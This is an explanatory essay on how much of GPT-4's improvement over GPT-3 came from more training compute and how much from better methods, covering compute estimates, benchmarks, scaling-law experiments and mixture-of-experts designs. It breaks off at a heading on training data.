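# From GPT-3 to GPT-4: how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from new methods

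## What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 does far better on standard tests of knowledge and coding, and also does well on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-3.5, a model released between the two, scored in the bottom 10%.

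Over those 34 months, OpenAI increased the computation it used for training by an estimated factor of about 65. It also changed the model's design and the text it learned from, and added stages of training that GPT-3 never had. Anyone who wants to extrapolate from the period needs to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, because the two have different limits. More computation requires chips, electricity and money, while better methods require research, though other laboratories can often copy a method cheaply once one has found it.

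### Pretraining, tuning and training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole word or part of one. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine how it processes them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The average prediction error is called the loss, and pretraining aims to reduce it. The model picks up knowledge of grammar, geography and programming because that knowledge helps it predict the next token.

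Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not always do what a user wants. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions of the same kind, since web pages contain both. Developers address this in two later stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both stages cost much less than pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate the cost at about 0.31% of the original training for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that combined the two stages.

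Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A short calculation gives the total from the size of the model and the amount of text, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, set it out. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which makes six in all:

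training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Attention typically uses less than 10% of the total compute in models like these.

### GPT-3, a well-documented model

Every number in the formula is public for GPT-3. The model has 174.6 billion parameters (usually rounded to 175 billion), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

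Brown and colleagues also described how they chose GPT-3's training text. They began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut it to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled good reference texts and removing near-duplicates. They then added a second, more selective web collection, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. They did not sample these sources in proportion to their size, so the model processed Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. The choice of data was therefore already part of the method in 2020, and a later team could improve it without using more text.

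GPT-3's design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes the approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of model, data and length of training. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, each on the same 300 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose. GPT-3 itself received no instruction tuning or RLHF.

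### GPT-4, an estimated one

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. Both models belong to the broad family of neural networks called Transformers, but GPT-4 accepts images as well as text. OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data and then applied RLHF. In the technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model series, credits OpenAI with a new openness about strengths and weaknesses in that report. That is fair for results and known flaws, but outsiders have had to estimate the inputs to training.

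The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the duration of the run, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation in large runs. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a duration of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4.

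A rough calculation suggests these numbers are plausible. Performing 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days requires a sustained rate of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If OpenAI used Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip of the time with a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it needed between 16,000 and 27,000 of them, allowing for chips running well below their peak. That is a large but believable cluster for 2022.

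Dividing 2.1 × 10²⁵ by 3.14 × 10²³ gives 67, and dividing the rounder figures, 2 × 10²⁵ by 3.1 × 10²³, gives about 65. The rest of the discussion uses 65, although the second digit is not meaningful.

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is very uncertain. Epoch AI's list of the largest models labels it "Low-precision", while the guide to the database gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, based on second-hand reports about hardware and training duration. The "Speculative" label stands for a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from 2 to 2,000 times the compute of GPT-3. Both ends of that range are hard to believe. The upper end would put GPT-4 above Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025 and which has the highest estimate on the same list. The lower end is hard to reconcile with a statement by the developer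 Inflection that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which Inflection reported 10²⁵ FLOP, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Inflection may also have been relying on hearsay. A factor of three either way, or a ratio between roughly 20 and 200, seems a sensible working range, but it is a judgement rather than a calculated interval.

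Performance tends to follow the number of doublings of compute, so the uncertainty in the compute estimate matters less than it seems. A 65-fold increase is about six doublings, and the range from 20-fold to 200-fold is about 4.3 to 7.6 doublings.

How OpenAI divided the compute between model size and training text is even less certain. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. The estimated compute would have been enough to train GPT-4 on about 1.9 trillion tokens if it used all 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, or nearly ten trillion tokens if it used a fifth of them. Before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a meetup that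 GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, would use much more compute and would handle only text, according to the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions*. He was wrong about text and, if Erdil's figure is right, about size.

All these figures are for the final training run. They exclude earlier experiments, as Epoch AI notes about its own figures, and OpenAI surely ran many. The factor of 65 therefore compares two finished models and doesn't show how research spending grew.

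### The models in between and the size of the gain

OpenAI released several other models between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In mid-2021 it introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on program code, and InstructGPT followed in January 2022. During 2022 OpenAI released the models it came to group under the name GPT-3.5, and on 30 November it released ChatGPT, a chat service built on one of them. When GPT-4 launched, the Dutch news site Tweakers reported OpenAI's statement that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first test run of its new training system (*OpenAI kondigt GPT-4-model aan dat afbeeldingen en tekst als input kan gebruiken*).

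Three tests give an idea of the distance covered. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a situation continues) | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |

MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Blind guessing earns 25%, and GPT-3 scored only 19 points higher. In HumanEval, the model writes a Python function to fit a description, and the function counts as correct only if it passes a set of automatic checks. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and people score 95.6% on it.

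The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores are OpenAI's own, from its 2023 report. GPT-3's HellaSwag score comes from the GPT-3 paper, and its other two scores come from the papers that introduced the tests. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured 43.9 on MMLU in 2020, and OpenAI's Codex team measured 0 on HumanEval in 2021. The rows therefore mix results from different teams and years.

Prompting also differs. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the task. The examples do not change the model's parameters. All three models saw five examples for MMLU and none for HumanEval. On HellaSwag, Brown and colleagues determined GPT-3's choice of ending by comparing the probability it gave to each candidate, whereas OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options of a multiple-choice question and asked for a letter. Such details can change a score substantially.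 On WebQuestions, a quiz of factual questions, the same GPT-3 model scored 14.4% with no examples and 41.5% with a full set of them.

The GPT-4 scores in the table are for the base model. OpenAI ran these benchmarks before RLHF and used the tuned model for the human exams, so RLHF on GPT-4 cannot explain the rise from 43.9 to 86.4 on MMLU. It might explain many of the changes users noticed, which these benchmarks barely measure.

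The gain also came at different times on different tests. GPT-3.5 had already achieved 61% of the total rise on MMLU and 72% of the rise on HumanEval, but only 39% of the rise on HellaSwag. GPT-3's zero on HumanEval is also hard to interpret, because the model would have scored zero whether it was close to writing working programs or far from it. Anyone who attributes a percentage of the improvement to compute therefore has to specify the test.

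### Measuring a method in units of compute

Comparing the benefit of a better method with that of more compute requires a common unit. A few points on one exam and a few points on another are not the same amount of progress, and neither converts directly into a lower loss. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a method. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 50 on a test, and adding a new method with the same compute raises the score to 60. If the model would have needed an estimated 5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach 60 without the method, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

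Estimating C′ is the hard part, because it takes either a larger model trained without the method or a trend to stand in for one. Often only a lower bound is available. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and some other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a factor of 20 in compute. This doesn't make Toolformer the better model overall, since a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, while extra pretraining tends to help a bit with everything. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular test and a particular family of models.

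Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. An Epoch AI newsletter essay on software progress illustrates this with a graph of capability against compute, where a better method shifts the line to the left because the same capability takes less compute. Training compute grew 65 times between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so if the methods of 2023 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 10 over those of 2020, effective compute grew 65 × 10 = 650 times.

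Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, which gives a natural way to state shares. If scale contributed a factor of 65 and methods a factor of 10, the share of scale is log 65 divided by log 650, or 64%. If methods also contributed a factor of 65, each share would be half. The factor of 10 is only an illustration, and the real one has to be estimated from experiments and statistics. The formula also works only if the factor for methods is the same at every level of compute.

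### What counts as scale and what counts as method

Dividing the gain between compute and methods also requires a rule for classifying each change. The simplest rule counts more training compute as scale and anything that improves the result at a fixed amount of compute as method.

Under this rule, a change in training data can count as either scale or method. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 600 billion tokens of the same mixture instead of 300 billion, compute would have doubled and any improvement would have counted as scale, though people would ordinarily say that the model had more data. If OpenAI had kept to 300 billion tokens but filtered them better, compute would have stayed the same and any improvement would have counted as method. Epoch AI draws the line in the same place, and warns in its essay that the common phrase "algorithmic progress" hides how much of that progress may be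 due to better data. Dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and training text also counts as method. The best-known example is the Chinchilla allocation of 2022, which favoured smaller models and more tokens.

Instruction tuning and RLHF count almost entirely as method because they add so little compute. Faster chips count as scale because they help the model only by making more operations affordable. Image training is harder to classify. Any compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 to read images would count as scale, but it may have done little for the model's performance on text. In OpenAI's table of exam results, a version of GPT-4 without vision matches the full model on the bar exam and comes close on most other exams.

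The rule can also mislead when a developer trains a small model on text generated by a larger one, a technique called distillation. The usual count includes only the small model's compute, so the gain appears to come from a better method even though it also relied on the large amount of compute used to train the larger model.

### Why the division depends on the order

Even with perfect measurements and an agreed rule, there may be no single correct percentage. An invented case with round numbers makes this plain. Suppose a test gives the following scores:

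| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Small compute budget | 40 | 50 |
| Large compute budget | 60 | 80 |

The total gain is 40 points, from 40 to 80. Compute and the new methods can validly be added in either order, but the order changes how much of the gain is credited to each. If compute is added first, it brings 20 points and the methods bring another 20, an even split. If the methods are added first, they bring 10 points and compute brings 30, so compute is credited with three quarters of the gain.

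Of the 40-point gain, compute alone accounts for 20 points and the new methods alone account for 10. The remaining 10 points appear only when both are present, which statisticians call an interaction. If the two causes are added one at a time, those 10 points are credited to whichever is added second.

The Shapley value is a standard solution. It averages each cause's contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be added. Scale gets the average of 20 and 30, which is 25 points, and method gets the average of 20 and 10, which is 15. Their shares of the whole gain are 62.5% and 37.5%. With two causes, this method splits the interaction equally between them. The split is fair in the sense that it treats both causes alike, but it is a convention rather than a finding from the data. Dividing "method" into data, design and tuning gives four causes and 24 possible orders, which can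 change the average for scale.

The size of the interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. In ratios, compute alone multiplies the invented score by 1.5, and the methods alone multiply it by 1.25. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined factor would be 1.875. The actual factor is 2, so most of the interaction disappears. The averaged shares hardly change in this example, but they could in others.

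Real language models show interactions of this kind. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose by about 10 points over a plain prompt, while their smallest model's fell by almost 20. A prompt format uses no training compute, so it is a method, and here its effect changed sign with scale. Davidson and colleagues mention a milder case, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step. It typically helps larger models more. A method is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. If many of the advances between 2020 and 2023 were scale-dependent, a good part of the gain came from the interaction between compute and methods, and two careful analysts could report quite different percentages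 from the same facts.

Public results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 also fill only two of the four cells, old methods with a small compute budget and new methods with a large one. OpenAI has nearly filled a third, new methods with a small budget. It fitted a curve of the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C the training compute and a, b and c are constants, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, and it also implies what loss the new methods would have reached with GPT-3's budget. But that loss measures prediction of OpenAI's internal program code, and the company has published no GPT-3 result on that code for comparison. Filling the last cell would require a model trained with 2020 methods on a 2023 budget. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for GPT-4's compute, and no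 developer has reported spending that much on a model with outdated methods.

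## Experiments on model design and on the balance of size and data

Researchers can compare old and new methods directly at small scale. They train two models that differ in one respect on the same data, then measure the compute-equivalent gain of the change by comparing how much compute each model needs to reach a given loss. These experiments isolate causes better than comparisons of released models do, but they are run at a far smaller scale than GPT-3, so their relevance to the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 depends on how well the results hold at larger scales.

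### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a series of well-known design changes this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time. For each variant, they tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and recorded the compute needed to reduce the loss to 5.3. The current version of the paper, revised in 2026, gives different figures from the first version of November 2025.

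| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the training algorithm | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network, which keeps training stable. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple non-linear step inside each layer. None of the changes to these components improves the model as much as doubling the compute would.

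Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time, and compared it with the complete modern Transformer. The product of the individual gains was a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was a factor of 7.9. For four changes made since the first Transformer of 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain 1.33. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T because the parts around it no longer match. An experiment that swaps a single part therefore measures the effect of the mismatch along with the effect of the part itself.

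The joint figures are approximate because they come from trend lines fitted to many runs. Reading the compute off individual runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

Some of these changes also cannot explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, because GPT-3 already had them or something that worked about as well. It normalised before each attention and feed-forward layer, lowered its learning rate on a cosine schedule, and used Adam, which performed about as well as AdamW in these tests. The remaining changes are rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Their separate gains multiply to 1.84 if sinusoidal encoding is used as a stand-in for GPT-3's encoding. Their joint gain is probably lower, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4 uses any of them.

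### The large gain that came before GPT-3

The same team then asked whether such gains stay constant as compute grows. It trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted each family with a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is the loss, C the training compute, 1.9 an estimate of the loss that no model could get below on this text, and A and α fitted constants. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, its lead widens with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4.

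Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they take as representative of 2023. At that budget, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, the Chinchilla allocation, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, well below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated statistically for 2012 to 2023.

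The extrapolation assumes that the curves hold up to 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-times rule. GPT-3 used 24 times as much compute as the end point of the extrapolation, and GPT-4 about 1,600 times as much. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 3,360.

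The factor of 352, the most uncertain number, does not apply to this period because GPT-3 was already a Transformer. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to roughly 10. On a logarithmic scale, the 65-fold rise in compute then accounts for 64% of the gain, before counting any contribution from better data, instruction tuning or RLHF.

The choice of starting point matters because of the different slopes. Suppose OpenAI had built GPT-4 as an exact enlargement of GPT-3, with the same design and 65 times the compute. New methods would have contributed nothing relative to GPT-3, but the fitted exponents imply that the design's advantage over an LSTM would still have grown about fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. In their example, a series of ever larger Transformers with one fixed improvement appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency against LSTMs and nothing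 against ordinary Transformers. A yearly rate of "algorithmic progress" measured from an old baseline therefore can't simply be applied to the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Two rules for dividing a compute budget

The factor of 3.7 comes from a choice every developer has to make: whether to use a given budget to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on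 less than twice as much text.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and found the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs. All three methods estimated that the best model size and number of tokens each grow as compute raised to a power near 0.5, so with ten times the compute, both should be about three times larger.

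Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its runs and often measured the loss partway through, before the model had settled, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Many of the models in that study also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that adds another cause, which is that the 2020 study did not count the embedding parameters. These turn tokens into numbers and make up a large part of a very small model.

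DeepMind tested its rule directly by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
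| LAMBADA | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

At fixed compute, a better balance of model size and data raised scores by 7.6 points on MMLU and 1.6 on HellaSwag. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and 16 points higher on HellaSwag. The better balance raised scores more on tests of knowledge than on tests of common sense, which makes sense if models learn facts mainly by training on more text.

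Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), its tokenizer and its mixture of sources. It was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include passages from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the pure language-modelling results. Still, this is the best controlled comparison near GPT-3's size, because one laboratory trained both models, drew on nearly the same data and used 1.8 times GPT-3's compute for each.

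### What GPT-3's loss should have cost

GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models like GPT-3 and Gopher undertrained for this reason, but adds that 20 is the best ratio only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it's cheaper to run.

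The formula from the DeepMind study shows how much the imbalance cost. In its published form it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third the penalty for limited training data.

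With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.06 and the data penalty 0.25, for a total loss of about 2.00. Most of GPT-3's possible improvement therefore lay in training on more data. According to the formula, a smaller model trained on more data could reach the same loss with less compute. The minimum is at about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, where a little extra compute would help equally whether it went into size or data. Training that model would take 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the 3.14 × 10²³ that OpenAI used. The loss of 2.00 is for a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts on DeepMind's text. It is not comparable to GPT-3's own loss, because OpenAI used different text and split it into tokens differently.

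There is something odd about this solution, which calls for almost 80 tokens per parameter when DeepMind's two other methods led to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered the results of 245 training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and fitted the formula again. The published constants described the runs poorly. Rounding caused part of the error, since changing an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% at typical amounts of data. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors at DeepMind confirmed. The corrected formula is

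L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and its optimum is close to 20 tokens per parameter. It puts GPT-3's data penalty at only 0.13, because it assigns more of the loss to the part that no model can remove. A model with 41 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens would match GPT-3, at 61% of its compute.

The estimated saving also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including them makes the saving almost disappear. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the DeepMind runs, and its constants likewise imply that reaching GPT-3's loss takes a little over 80% of GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 lies towards the data-poor end of the range, where the formula is least reliable.

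The table below applies each set of constants to GPT-3. The last column assumes that OpenAI had continued from GPT-3 with 65 times the compute and split the increase between model size and data according to the 2020 rule, which would have led to 3.7 trillion parameters and 0.93 trillion tokens.

| Constants | Share of GPT-3's compute needed for the same loss | Gain from the best balance at GPT-3's compute | Gain at 65 times that compute |
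|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 34% | 3.0 | 12 |
| The same, before rounding | 42% | 2.4 | 9 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 61% | 1.6 | 4 |
| The same, with the five outlying runs | 82% | 1.2 | 2 |

The gain from the Chinchilla allocation grows with compute in every row, so the method is scale-dependent. With the corrected constants, OpenAI would have gained a factor of 1.6 by applying it in 2020, and would have lost a factor of 4 by ignoring it by 2023. The credit the method gets therefore depends on whether it is added before or after the extra compute.

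The constants also affect Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3.7, which they calculated with the published, rounded version. Repeating their calculation with the corrected constants gives about 2.4, which lowers the product of 10 to about 6. Their figure also assumes a developer who follows the 2020 rule exactly, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-3. At GPT-3's compute budget, their version of the rule calls for 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's choice was far less lopsided, so there was less to gain from correcting the balance later.

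### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from one design, the mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary "dense" Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Only the chosen experts process the token, so the model can have many more parameters for the same compute per token.

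Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the mixture-of-experts design, because routing is hard to get working in very small models. They reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a gain of at most 2 times. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher range of 7 to 11 times. The lower end comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same compute per token. The upper end comes from comparing the training time of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from 2024, with that of Meta's dense Llama 3.1. It is weak evidence of the gain from mixture-of-experts alone, because the two models also differ in chips, data and much else.

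Researchers also disagree about whether the gain grows with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the benefit of additional experts shrank as models got larger, but they point out that it held the number of training tokens fixed and so may have underestimated the design's benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that instead found that the gain rises with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The factor of 2 is probably too low for a well-built model at GPT-4's scale, but it may be about right for what developers could achieve in 2022.

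It is uncertain whether any of this applies to GPT-4. Unofficial reports since 2023 have described it as a mixture of experts, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

How well OpenAI balanced GPT-4's size and data also depends on how many of its reported 1.8 trillion parameters are used for each token. If all of them are, the estimated compute was enough for only about one token per parameter, and GPT-4 was even shorter of data for its size than GPT-3. If only a fifth are, the compute was enough for about 27 tokens per active parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. GPT-4 therefore probably gained from both a sparse design and a better balance, or from neither. OpenAI is unlikely to have ignored the widely discussed Chinchilla result, published in March 2022, but it may have started training GPT-4 too soon afterwards to apply it.

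### Gains that change between two small models

Sanderson and colleagues sort methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested the distinction by training two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated a method's gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss by the number needed with the method.

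| Method | Classified as | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention are variants of standard attention that need fewer computing resources. Both made the smaller model worse but roughly matched the plain model at the larger size. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their distinction, and the direction of the change fits. But neither method beat the plain model, and the upper rows of the table fit the theory badly. The combined gain of the supposedly independent methods fell by about half when the model only doubled in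 size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would be left at the size of GPT-3. The experiment can't establish a trend in either direction because it used only two sizes and a fixed number of steps, but it does show the risk of assuming that a gain measured in a small model will hold in one a thousand times larger.

The list also contains little that was new after GPT-3. OpenAI had already used layer normalisation and a form of sparse attention in GPT-3. Rotary encoding and FlashAttention came later.

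### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Drawing on evidence of this kind, Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of its size-to-data balance, changes to the core learning method have brought "probably <10×" in training efficiency since 2018. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 in total to the smaller components tested by Gundlach and colleagues, and perhaps another 2 to the tricks they left out. He works this out to about 30% a year, which would compound to a factor of 2.1 over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

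Most of the estimate rests on the same experiments, so it is not independent evidence. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he raised his figure from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected to the first version. His category leaves out data, RLHF and techniques for handling long passages of text, all of which he considers important.

One of those readers answered with a list of methods that the experiments had not covered, including Muon, a newer training algorithm that the reader credits with a factor of about 2. This objection is weaker for the period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because most of the listed methods come from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were released well after GPT-4. One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that their study deliberately stops in 2023. A more serious gap is that outside experiments cannot test any methods OpenAI developed itself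 and never published.

The small size of the experiments is a problem even where the gain appears not to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the post-2017 changes as equally useful at every scale because their modern and older Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. Such a difference is very hard to detect in small models. But GPT-4 used about a hundred million times the compute of their largest run, and if the measured exponents are accurate and hold over that range, the gain from these changes would roughly double.

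Imperfect tuning can bias the results in either direction. A developer has to choose a learning rate, a batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) and many other settings, and a good method can look poor if they are wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128, but other researchers have almost closed the gap between SGD and Adam with the right settings. If the older methods had worse settings than the newer ones in these tests, the measured gains are too high. Poor settings have also affected real development, since the Kaplan allocation rested partly on badly matched learning-rate schedules and influenced the design of large models for two years.

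Some important work doesn't appear in these measurements. FlashAttention reorganises the attention step to suit the memory of a graphics chip. It performs the same calculation, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, yet it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. Methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips also save no FLOP, and some kinds of normalisation do more to prevent failed runs than to save compute.

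Such work mostly keeps efficiency from falling as clusters grow. One reader's reply to Byrnes, drafted largely by an AI model, lists a utilisation of 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, on about 6,000 chips, and 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, on 16,000. Byrnes attributes the steady percentage to constant effort, because faster chips and larger clusters would otherwise have pushed it down. The rule that more training compute counts as scale also counts everything this engineering made possible as scale. Part of the 65-fold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore depended on research, and OpenAI could not have achieved it with money and chips alone.

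## Experiments on training data

To measure the value of better data, researchers train the same model with the same compute on different text. Any improvement counts as a gain from new methods, even if the new dataset is larger than the old one.

### GPT-3's mixture

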